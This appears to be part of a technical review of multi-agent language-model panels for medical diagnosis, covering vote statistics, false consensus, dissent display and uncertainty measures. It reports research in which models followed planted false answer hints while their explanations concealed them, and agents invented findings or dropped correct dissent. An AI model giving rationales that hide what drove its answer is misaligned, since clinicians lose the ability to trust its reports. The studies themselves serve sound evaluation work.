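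Using models from different companies seems the natural remedy, and it helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact chance that two agents with error rates p₁ and p₂ both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two agents each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both would accept 1 percent of false claims. This shared error rate would rise to 4.2 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using one method of reading the models' internal activity. At 0.26, their average across families, it would be 3.3 percent. Halving each agent's error rate to 5 percent would reduce shared errors more, to 2.0 percent even at the higher correlation. In Gorbett and colleagues' data,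 mixing families lowered shared errors slightly with one method and raised them slightly with another. Kohli found that the three most correlated pairs of models each combined models from different companies.

A mixed panel had one clear advantage in the Nguyen Van study. On VM14K, unanimous first votes from three different models were right more often than those from three copies of Qwen3-32B (86 against 80 percent), although they occurred on fewer questions (40 against 72 percent). After consultation, the difference in accuracy nearly disappeared (73.5 against 72.7 percent). Anyone using three different models should therefore look at the votes cast before consultation.

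### What "four of five" means for the invented patient

When four of five agents vote for pneumonia and one votes for embolism, the chance of pneumonia could be well above or below 80 percent. Assume for simplicity that the patient has one or the other, that both were equally likely beforehand, and that each agent is independently right 70 percent of the time. Each vote for pneumonia then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.7/0.3, and the vote for embolism divides them by the same amount. The three-vote lead gives odds of about 12.7 to 1, or a 93 percent chance of pneumonia. If each agent is right only 60 percent of the time, the same vote gives a 77 percent chance.

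The starting odds also matter. If embolism had been four times as likely as pneumonia before the vote, the 93 percent would fall to 76 percent. Shared errors lower the figure too. A crude adjustment is to count the five votes as 1.5, which shrinks the three-vote lead in proportion. The original 93 percent then falls to about 68 percent, slightly worse than asking one agent.

Five votes are also a very small sample. If the agents were random draws from a large pool of similar agents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the pool that favours pneumonia would run from about 28 to 99 percent. Fifty votes that split 40 to 10 would narrow it to between 66 and 90 percent. Both intervals estimate how similar agents would vote, not how likely the patient is to have pneumonia.

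Most of a model's answers to a question can agree and still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80 percent of the full-size model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. At the same level of agreement, the error rate for a smaller version that reasoned step by step was 28 percent, so no fixed conversion from vote share to probability of error could be right for both.

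A hospital could estimate the chance of error by running the panel on old cases with confirmed diagnoses, grouping them by first vote, and counting the mistakes in each group. Suppose the panel's first vote was four to one for 200 earlier patients with similar symptoms, and its answer was wrong for 30 of them. The observed error rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 21 percent. With only 20 such patients and three mistakes, the rate would still be 15 percent, but the interval would be roughly 3 to 38 percent.

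Wang and colleagues used the same idea to decide which questions their system should answer. They grouped questions by whether the eight answers agreed immediately, later or never. A conventional single cut-off for all questions, set for a 10 percent error rate, resulted in 15.7 percent. With separate cut-offs and a 15 percent limit on errors, the system could answer 55 percent of the immediately unanimous MedQA questions, and 9 percent of those answers were wrong. Every vote in that group was unanimous, so the team had to rank the questions by other signals, such as whether the answer held up after a search for evidence against it. When the team pooled two exam sets for calibration, the system could not answer any questions within its target error rate, which suggests that a hospital should not rely on error rates measured at another hospital.

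Even a hospital's own figures can mislead. If doctors diagnosed some past patients with pneumonia without scanning them for a clot, the records will count a missed embolism as a correct diagnosis of pneumonia. An average over all four-to-one votes may also hide more frequent or more harmful errors when embolism is the minority answer. When the underlying model is updated, the hospital has to start the count again.

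Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for use where confirmed diagnoses are scarce. It involves asking two agents separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that pneumonia is the more likely diagnosis and that embolism is. If both agents accept both claims, they share an error, and this is clear even if the true diagnosis is unknown. The check misses cases where both agents confidently name the wrong illness and reject the right one, which is the mistake a clinician most needs to catch.

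### Measuring agreement on a whole ranking

A vote records only each agent's favourite treatment, but a measure of agreement can use each agent's full order of preference when there are several options. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a measure for cancer care. Seven agents play roles that include an oncologist, a nurse and a patient advocate. Each scores seven options, such as surgery, chemotherapy and watchful waiting, from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). The scores form a consensus matrix, with a row for each agent and a column for each treatment.

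The system then calculates Kendall's W, a standard statistic for agreement between rankings. It turns each agent's scores into ranks and adds up the ranks that each treatment received. If the agents all have the same order, the totals are far apart, and if their orders are random, the totals are close together:

W = 12S / (N²(K³ − K))

N is the number of agents and K the number of treatments. S is the sum of the squared differences between each treatment's total and the average total. W runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If W is 0.7 or lower, the system asks the agents furthest from the group to reconsider, for at most three rounds in all.

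Han and colleagues report an average W of 0.823 and an average accuracy of 87.5 percent on five medical benchmarks, compared with 83.8 percent for the best rival system. *Multi-Agent Consensus Matrix Modeling for Medical Decision-Making*, by Yan, Ni and colleagues, gives the same figures in an almost identical abstract, though its list of authors is largely different. The two papers should count as one set of results.

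W can be very high even when the agents disagree about the choice that matters. Suppose four agents rank surgery first and chemotherapy second, three rank them the other way round, and all seven put the other five options in the same order. W is then 0.98, which would appear on a screen as almost perfect agreement even though the agents split four to three on the first choice.

Ranks also discard the strength of an agent's opinion. The system weights all of an agent's scores by the same factor, based on its stated confidence, so their order and W stay the same. The weights do affect which agents the system asks to reconsider and which treatment it chooses. An agent's scores also count for less the more clinical concerns it lists. A clinician might well want to read the opinion of an agent with three concerns first, but that agent has 42 percent of the weight of an equally confident agent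 with none.

All seven agents run on versions of one model, Qwen-2.5-72B, and the system asks outliers to reconsider, so a high final W has the same weaknesses as a unanimous final vote. The first-round W would be better to display, but it would still need to be checked against past cases before anyone could read it as a chance of error.

Another option is to compare the agents' reasons. Wang and colleagues measured whether the eight written reasons behind a unanimous answer supported one another. On MedQA, this measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 59, slightly better than the 50 that a vote count gives when every answer is unanimous.

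### How to show the votes

Four rules for a display follow from this evidence. The count of past cases in the table is the invented one from above.

| Rule | What the invented patient's screen would show | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Show first votes beside final votes | First votes: 4 pneumonia, 1 embolism. Final votes: 5 pneumonia. | On exam questions, first votes detected errors better than final votes |
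| Mark who switched | Agent 5 changed from embolism to pneumonia. No new test results. | Whether any agent switched had an AUROC of 64–67 on MedQA and 59–63 on VM14K |
| Say whether the agents share a model | All five agents run on the same model. | Three different models gave more reliable unanimous first votes on VM14K |
| Give counts instead of bare percentages | 4 of 5 agents. Wrong in 30 of 200 past cases with this first vote. | Statistical reasoning only |

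Marking the switch adds little for software that already has the first votes, since the two signals are about equally good. For a clinician, it also points to the argument the panel dropped, which can be the correct one, according to the audit of false consensus. The line about models needs careful wording because "five different models" could suggest five independent opinions, and the measured correlations show that they are not independent. A vote reported as "80 percent" looks like a probability and hides how few agents voted, while "4 of 5" at least shows the size of the panel.

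All four rules are untested as displays. Nguyen Van and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested software on exam questions without any clinicians, so their results don't show how people react to a split vote. The first two rules rest on signals that detected errors in those tests. The wording about shared models and the use of counts are inferences about what a reader will understand.

Showing first votes could also produce too many warnings. In the Nguyen Van study, the first votes were split on 10 to 59 percent of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the final votes were split on 3 to 35 percent. A clinician who sees a split vote for every second patient may soon start to ignore them.

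## How to find and show the dissenting argument

A doctor who sees a first vote of four to one knows that one agent disagreed, but the agent's reason is more useful. In the invented case, the reason is a swollen calf that the other four agents never mentioned. To show it, the software has to save the dissenting argument before consultation, link it to the patient's record and display it beside the majority's argument. Someone also has to decide which dissents are worth a doctor's attention, because many will be wrong.

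### How panels lose a correct dissent

False consensus is agreement among agents that does not come from independent checks of the evidence. Zhu, Gu and colleagues investigated its causes in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. Their method, MedAgentAudit, began with 3,600 logs of discussions in six multi-agent systems. A language model proposed labels for the failures in 720 of the logs, and two clinical experts condensed the labels into ten types. Two experts then labelled 360 more logs separately. Their labels agreed fairly well, and they found no failure outside the ten types.

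The audit itself covered 14,400 cases. These were 600 exam-style questions, half of them about medical images, which each of the six systems answered with four different underlying models. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, read the discussions as they unfolded and marked failures without interfering. Four of the ten types bear most directly on dissent:

| Failure | What the label means | Share of audited cases | Marked failures that experts confirmed |
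|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of initial views | Agents restate earlier opinions without adding information or rechecking the evidence | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
| Authority bias | The agent that writes the conclusion accepts a view because of the speaker's role, or because the text is long and full of jargon | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| Neglected contradictions | Agents give the same answer for incompatible reasons, and the conclusion ignores the clash | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
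| Suppressed correct minority | An agent in the minority is right, and the conclusion keeps the wrong majority answer | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |

In one case of suppressed dissent, three agents judged whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The radiology agent correctly said yes, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents said no. The lead agent noted that imaging expertise was relevant but sided with the other two because they were the majority. Deferring to the radiology agent's title would have given the right answer here, but it doesn't solve the problem. On a pelvic scan, another lead agent followed the radiology agent against two other agents, and the auditor marked that as authority bias. Both lead agents failed to look at the image again.

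Agents can vote unanimously even when their reasons contradict each other. Three agents agreed on which lymph nodes count as distant in cancer of the oesophagus, but they relied on incompatible staging rules, and their shared answer was wrong. The lead agent attributed the differences to terminology. Software that looks for dissent only when the votes are split would miss this case.

None of the four percentages is the chance that a panel's answer is wrong. A whole case is marked for repetition if an agent restates a diagnosis even once, including a correct one. The denominator for suppressed minorities includes cases in which no agent held a correct minority view, so the percentage does not measure how often such a view loses when there is one.

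The auditor also raised false alarms. Six clinical experts checked 400 of its judgments, with three experts reviewing each one, and confirmed 152 of the 200 failures it had marked. If the confirmation rates in the table held for every case, authority bias would affect about 19 percent of cases and suppression about 3.6 percent. The experts found no missed suppression among 20 steps the auditor had not marked, but that sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of one in ten.

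Authority bias also varied widely between models. On text questions, lead agents showed it in 2.3 percent of first-round conclusions with GPT-5.2 and 29.2 percent with the much smaller Qwen-3. On image questions, every model had a rate of at least 37 percent. Across all questions, the rate rose from 35 percent in the first round to 69 percent in the third. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the bias strengthening during discussion. However, only 96 conclusions came from a third round, compared with 4,802 from a first, and the cases that lasted that long were probably the hardest.

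### Turning a first answer into a disagreement the doctor can check

Software could recover a lost dissent in five steps. Researchers have built versions of most of them, usually to grade AI-written text, but the whole sequence is a proposal that still needs testing with clinicians.

The system should save each agent's answer, reasons and quotations before the agents read one another's work. A log that began after consultation would often miss the dissent, because most lone dissenters in the study by Nguyen Van and colleagues had switched by then, whether or not they were right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) saves this first record for three agents, which then debate for two rounds and must state in each round whether they changed position and why. Those statements would show whether agent 5 dropped embolism as a diagnosis because another agent explained the calf finding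 or only because it was outvoted.

**Splitting an agent's reasons into claims lets the doctor check each one separately.** *MedProbeBench* (2026) breaks medical guidelines into single claims, each with its references and a type such as factual, diagnostic or therapeutic. Agent 5 might have written, "The swollen left calf suggests a leg clot, so rule out embolism before treating for pneumonia alone." This contains a fact (the calf is swollen), an interpretation (the swelling suggests a clot) and a recommendation (rule out embolism). The doctor can check the fact at the bedside in seconds.

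Some systems discard weak claims at this stage. The system in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) extracts claims from research abstracts and drops those that a language model scores as barely relevant to the patient or poorly validated. This filter keeps noise out of a literature search, but in a panel it could delete the dissent, because a model that overlooked the calf may also score claims about it as irrelevant.

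**Each claim should link to a finding in the record**, because agents sometimes invent findings. MedAgentAudit recorded an invented or misread fact in 16.63 percent of cases. In one, an agent chose the right answer about an image but described a specimen label as a surgical clamp. The group built on that description and agreed unanimously on the wrong answer.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) contains instructions for a model that checks claims against a clinician's summary. The model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed, and treats certainty as part of the claim. If the summary mentions a possible clot, the claim that the patient has a clot counts as contradicted. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) distinguishes claims that overstate a quotation from claims that add something new. If a note reads "left calf swollen", the claim "the patient has a leg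 clot" overstates the record, while "the patient recently took a long flight" adds to it.

An unsupported claim may still be true, because the record may be incomplete. If it doesn't mention a flight, for example, the doctor can ask the patient about one. The models that check claims can also make mistakes, so the screen should show the quotation itself beside the claim.

**Matching opposing claims.** The software next has to find what the majority said about the same finding. MedProbeBench first compares wording, dividing the number of words two claims share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It accepts close matches immediately and sends the rest to a language model that compares meaning. This works for finding claims that agree but would be dangerous for finding conflicts, because "The left calf is swollen" and "the left calf is not swollen" share five of six words and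 mean the opposite. A better approach for this step is *MArgE* (2025), which collects arguments from several language models and labels the relation between two arguments as "support" or "attack".

**Classify the conflict.** Pozzi and colleagues argued that the cause of a disagreement tells a doctor what to do next. Three causes cover most of what a panel is likely to produce:

| Type of conflict | Example | What the doctor can do |
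|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | One agent uses the swollen calf and the others do not mention it | Examine the calf |
| Different reading of the same evidence | One agent attributes the swelling to a clot and another to an old injury | Ask about the injury or scan the leg |
| Different weighing of harms | All agents think a clot is unlikely, but only one would scan for it | Decide with the patient which risk is worse |

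The dispute over the ventricles was a difference in reading the scan, which only another look could settle. The four agents' silence about the calf is harder to classify, because they may have overlooked it or treated it as unimportant. The system could prompt each of them separately to assess the calf before it labels the conflict. Kuai and colleagues gave MDTRoom a view for conflicts between agents.

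### Whether the stated reason is the real one

All five steps work on what an agent wrote, but a language model's written reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and three recent studies suggest that models' medical rationales are often unfaithful.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They blanked out one reasoning step at a time and asked again, which changed the answer for only about one step in ten. When they added false hints, such as "the correct answer is option B", the models chose the wrong option in 74 to 85 percent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did about half the time.

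In a similar test, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 questions. Deleting a named concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3 percent of the time. Pairs of models agreed on 81 percent of answers but shared just 8.8 percent of the concepts they cited. The 8.8 percent figure probably exaggerates the difference in reasoning, because even two runs of the same model shared only 3 to 14 percent of their concepts. The measure seems to count different wordings as different concepts.

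Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed parts of the questions instead of deleting them. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", one model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. In 72.9 percent of such edits, across the models whose reasoning they could read, neither the rationale nor the answer reflected the change.

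However, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a reason was fake. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions for Xu and colleagues and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. A good diagnosis usually rests on several findings, so a doctor wouldn't abandon it because one of five was removed. This may also explain why correct answers in the study by Bolla and colleagues depended less on any single concept than wrong ones did, although the researchers suspect shortcuts are the reason. The results with false hints are stronger evidence of fake reasons, because the models followed the hints and mostly didn't mention them.

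A dissent can be useful even if its rationale doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, because the rationale can still point a doctor to a finding to check. If it mentions a swollen calf, the doctor can examine the calf without knowing what went on inside the model. The rationale is much weaker evidence that an independent expert considered the case and came to another view, and the screen shouldn't present it that way.

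The system can also test whether the finding an agent points to affected its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, notes that a rationale can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so only an intervention can reveal the cause. For agent 5, the software could run the case ten times with the calf finding and ten times without it. If the agent stops answering embolism when the finding is removed, the finding mattered. If it still answers embolism, either the other findings were enough or the stated reason played no part in the answer.

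### The dissent card

For the invented patient, the five steps would produce something like this:

| Dissent | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|
| Support | 1 of 5 agents at the first vote, with no instruction to object. It switched to pneumonia during consultation. No new test results. |
| Finding in the record | Nursing note: "left calf swollen" |
| Why it matters | The swelling can come from a leg clot, which can travel to the lung |
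| The majority's case | Pneumonia explains the fever, breathlessness and chest pain. None of the four agents mentioned the calf. |
| Type of conflict | Different evidence |
| Not in the record | Whether the swelling is new, and whether the patient has recently had surgery |
| What would settle it | CT scan of the lung arteries |

The card gives the majority's case as much room as the dissent. It leaves out the agent's role, because a doctor who reads "the cardiologist disagrees" might defer to a title that was assigned only by a prompt.

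Even a restrained card could lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. They answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an AI model's analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. The average rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one was 2.81 percent across the models, but it was 10.3 percent when the participant had started out right and the AI was wrong.

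One of those switches shows what could go wrong with a dissent card. A patient in an exam question had earwax but heard well. The AI warned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, and a participant gave up the correct answer for fear of missing that diagnosis. A card about a possible clot relies on much the same fear of missing something.

Cheng and colleagues attribute such switches partly to wording that encourages people to defer to authority, fix on one prominent detail or dwell on a possible loss. Their evidence is fairly weak because participants did not see the same facts worded differently, and they explained their changes only after learning the correct answers. Participants read a single AI analysis, so the results may not apply to a dissent shown beside a majority view. Still, it seems sensible to keep adjectives and warnings off the card and to put the quotation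 first. A radiology trial has compared formats for AI explanations, but these rules for a dissent card are inferences.

### When an unlikely diagnosis deserves a test

Most minority views are wrong. In the *Minority Sentinel* experiments, which used general rather than medical questions, three agents from different companies split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions. The minority was right in 25.5 percent of those splits. Always following it would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

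Software is not yet good at picking out the dissents that are right. When He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the debates, it overturned the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times. A small statistical classifier did better, with 39 correct reversals and nine wrong ones. It used patterns in the debate, such as how much endorsement each side received, but it missed most of the 175 cases in which the minority was right. In six of its nine wrong reversals, the minority looked convincing because it held its position, sounded confident or made seemingly independent arguments.

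A doctor can treat the more likely diagnosis, pneumonia, and also check for a clot. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how likely a clot is and how the harm of a needless test compares with the benefit of finding one.

Let p be the probability of a clot, C the harm of testing a patient who has none, and B the benefit of finding one. On average, testing does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

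which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

If finding a clot does 19 times as much good as a needless scan does harm, then C = 1, B = 19 and the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. A 10 percent chance of a clot is above that threshold, so the doctor should investigate. If B were 4, the threshold would be 20 percent and the doctor could investigate the same dissent later.

The idea comes from Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who introduced it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* Their question was when to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their equations, which give a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes: U₁ for treating a patient with the disease, U₂ for treating one without it, U₃ for leaving a patient with the disease untreated, and U₄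 for leaving a healthy one alone. The expected values are

treat: pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂

do not treat: pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄

The two are equal at the threshold, and solving for p gives C / (C + B) again. Here B is U₁ − U₃, the gain from treating a sick patient, and C is U₄ − U₂, the loss from treating a healthy one.

*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 model added testing. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower of the model's two thresholds, tests between them, and treats without testing above the upper one. The 5 percent figure simplifies the lower threshold by assuming that the scan is never wrong. If the scan finds only 80 percent of clots, and false alarms raise the average harm to patients without a clot from 1 to 1.5, the lower threshold rises to about 9 percent (1.5 / 16.7).

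The choice between first and final votes can decide which side of the threshold a patient falls on. In the earlier calculation, with independent agents that are each right 70 percent of the time, the four-to-one first vote left a 7 percent chance of a clot. The five-to-nil final vote would leave a 1.4 percent chance. With a threshold of 5 percent, the patient would get a scan based on the first vote but not the final one, although nothing about the patient has changed. The case for a scan is stronger after allowing for shared errors, which raises the chance of a clot after the first vote to 32 percent.

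These probabilities are only illustrations, and a hospital would need real ones. Suppose that 12 of its 200 earlier patients with a four-to-one vote for pneumonia had a clot. That is 6 percent, just above the threshold, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 3.5 to 10 percent. The hospital couldn't be sure that a scan was worthwhile on average, let alone for a particular patient with a swollen calf. Without such figures, the threshold would do little to prevent clinicians from being shown a card for every dangerous disease an agent can name and ordering needless scans as a result.

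The harms are just as hard to estimate. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to set a treatment threshold, which varies with the severity of the illness and with how the clinician and patient weigh the risks. Doctors usually weigh these risks by intuition. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out, they may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Xu and colleagues, who cite Pauker and Kassirer, weight a missed serious disease at 1 and a false alarm at 0.3 when they rank models. Those weights would give a threshold of 23 percent if used as B and C.

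A card could therefore read "worth a scan if you think the chance of a clot is above 5 percent" and let the doctor change the harms assumed in setting that threshold. It should not present a dissent as having "passed" the threshold, as if that were a medical fact. The doctor may also have a better estimate of the chance than the panel's, since there are established clinical scores for pulmonary embolism.

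### Dissent on demand

Some designs assign one agent to disagree. *Dialectic-Med* (2026) describes a debate about medical images in which one agent proposes a diagnosis and another opposes it. This guards against a panel that agrees too easily, but it can also create unwarranted doubt. The opposing agent objects for every patient, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so the fact that it objected doesn't help a doctor judge the chance of error. A doctor who took every such objection seriously would order too many tests.

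*Dialectic-Med* limits the problem with a third agent, a mediator, which checks whether the opponent's counter-evidence is visible in the image and logically sound. The debate ends when the opponent finds nothing new. The mediator is also a language model and may share the other agents' errors, but because the evidence must be visible in the image, a doctor can check it. An opponent should also be free to report that it found no good objection. One prompt in *MArgE* allows for this by telling the model to write mostly supporting arguments when it judges a claim to be true.

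An objection from an agent told to disagree can still point to a finding that the other agents missed. A panel can therefore show the objection, but should label it as assigned and leave it out of the vote count. The embolism argument came from an agent that was not told to disagree, so the first row of the card includes this fact.

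## Measuring and displaying uncertainty

A dissent card gives a doctor something to check, but it doesn't show how likely the panel's answer is to be wrong. An uncertainty signal is any number, word, colour or list that conveys the chance of error. Vote counts are one example. Developers can also get signals from a single model, for example by asking how confident it is or by giving it the same case several times. Most of these signals catch some errors, but they tend to work worst on cases that are too hard for the model.

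### Four reasons to be unsure

Low confidence can have several causes, and a doctor would respond to them differently.

| Source of uncertainty | In the invented case | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing patient data | The notes don't mention whether the patient has had recent surgery | Ask, examine or test |
| A hard case | Fever, breathlessness and chest pain fit both pneumonia and a clot | Order the test that separates them, and consider treating both while waiting |
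| An unfamiliar kind of patient | The patient has had a lung transplant, and few past cases had | Set the system's error rates aside and call a specialist |
| Unstable answers | The same agent answers pneumonia in one run and embolism in the next | Give the answer little weight |

A model can be highly confident in a diagnosis that fits all the known facts, even when too few facts are known. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. A model diagnoses appendicitis with 98 percent confidence, then drops the diagnosis when the patient mentions diarrhoea.

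Ren and colleagues therefore tested 27 ways of measuring confidence while revealing each of 583 cases in stages, from 1 percent of the information to all of it. No type of method did well throughout. Some that relied on stated confidence beat the others on doctor-patient dialogues but did markedly worse on exam-style case reports. The team's own method, MedConf, looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and sorts them into those the patient has, those that contradict the patient's account and those nobody has asked about. It then combines these into a score. In one set of tests, its AUROC was 12.9 points above the average of the other 27 methods, though an average is fairly easy to beat. Doctors may find the list of symptoms nobody has asked about more useful than the score.

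Separating the other causes is harder. Repeated answers can differ because the model is unstable, the case is hard, or a crucial fact is missing. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses repeated answers as a starting point for telling such causes apart, though on general questions. A panel could try something similar by answering the case twice, once for each possible value of the missing fact. If the agents settle on embolism when told of recent surgery and on pneumonia when told there was none, the doctor should ask about surgery. Repeated answers may give no warning that a patient is unfamiliar, since a model can give the same confident answer every time. To catch this, the software would have to compare the patient with the cases it was tested on.

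A single combined score does not show which kind of uncertainty is high. HetMedAgent, the system from Wang and colleagues, averages three uncertainty numbers, so it can send a case to a doctor without the score showing which action would help. Its measure of disagreement compares the meaning of findings from different tests. A heart tracing and an ultrasound can describe different things and both be right, so some of the measured disagreement may not be real conflict.

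### Calibration, with an example

A signal can be good in two ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, which is what the AUROC measures, and it can be well calibrated, so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a hospital has 100 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and groups them by the system's stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
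|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The system is well calibrated at 60 percent and overconfident above that. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives each one a weight equal to its share of the cases:

(20 × 0 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 15) / 100 = 10.5 points

The hospital could correct the display by showing "80%" wherever the system outputs 95%. But that group has only 50 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%.

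A low calibration error doesn't make a signal useful. This system was right in 73 of 100 cases, so it could reduce its error to zero by showing 73 percent every time, but the doctor would learn nothing about any particular patient and the AUROC would be 50. Halving the system's original confidence figures would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the cases would stay in the same order.

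An average can also hide large differences between fields. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. Averaged over the models, the calibration error ranged from 4.1 points for skin diseases to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. With so few questions, chance would produce an error of two points or more, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Differences in difficulty might explain it, since the team didn't control for them. The most accurate models weren't always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy, with 90.4 percent, but fifth in calibration, with an error of 9.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest error, at 6.0 points.

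### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain. The model receives the case and an instruction to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

In older models, stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, put 2,522 US licensing exam questions to nine models available in 2024. Each model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, and the AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 51 to 70. Stated confidence was no more useful for images. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4 percent of children's wrist X-rays. The AUROC was between 49 and 52 for all three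 models in that study.

Some newer models do better. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran four models 20 times on each of 94 multiple-choice radiology quiz cases. The last three columns show the AUROC for each signal.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence, first answer | Agreement among 20 answers | Both combined |
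|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 53 | 79 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 60 | 58 | 63 |

Stated confidence was a reasonable signal for GPT-5 and Claude but close to chance for Gemini, the most accurate of the four. A hospital would therefore have to test stated confidence again for each new model. With 94 cases, many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

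### Token probabilities

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability the model gave to the letter it chose.

In all nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues studied, this probability detected errors better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC ranged from 71 to 87. For GPT-4o, it was 87, compared with 70 for stated confidence. GPT-4o was right 98 percent of the time when the probability was above the best cut-off and 66 percent of the time when it was below. But that cut-off rounded to 100 percent, so a doctor who saw "99%" would have had to treat it as a warning. The raw figure is more useful for software that selects cases for review than for a person.

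Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, also found that a signal can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. They compared eight uncertainty signals in 12 models that answer questions about medical images. The probability of the answer letter was among the best signals for detecting errors in 11 of the 12 models, but for several models it was among the worst calibrated. They recommend using a signal that ranks well to decide when to withhold an answer, and a well-calibrated one for any confidence figure shown to clinicians.

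Some companies don't release token probabilities, which is why Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when the answer isn't a single letter. "Pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung" are the same diagnosis, but the model divides its probability among them.

### Asking several times

Software can instead put the same case to one model 10 or 20 times, with random variation in its answers turned on, and measure how well the answers agree. This works without access to the model's internals. Unlike the agents in a panel vote, the repeated runs have no separate roles, but shared errors limit both methods in the same way.

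The simplest measure is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. It ignores how the rest divide: the patterns AAABB and AAABC both give 60 percent, although the second is more scattered. Han and colleagues therefore also used an entropy score,

R = 1 − H / log₂ k, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i and k is the number of possible answers. R is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they spread evenly over every option. With five options, AAABB scores 0.58 and AAABC scores 0.41. In their tests, the two measures detected errors about equally well, but the entropy score was better calibrated.

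The combined signal in the table is the share of runs that gave an answer multiplied by their average stated confidence. If 12 of 20 runs answer A with an average confidence of 80 percent, A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. This signal had the highest AUROC for three of the four models. The team devised it after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases, so it may do less well on other cases. Repeated runs are also slow. Twenty runs took almost half an hour of processing per case with GPT-5 and about two minutes with GPT-4o. Ten runs gave similar results, and running them in parallel would shorten the wait.

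When answers are free text, the software must also recognize different wordings of the same diagnosis. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, had the model group its 15 answers to each question by meaning, then withheld the answer if the 15 were spread too widely across groups. The questions concerned 706 medical images. Withholding answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7 to 76.3 percent, but left only 334 of the questions answered.

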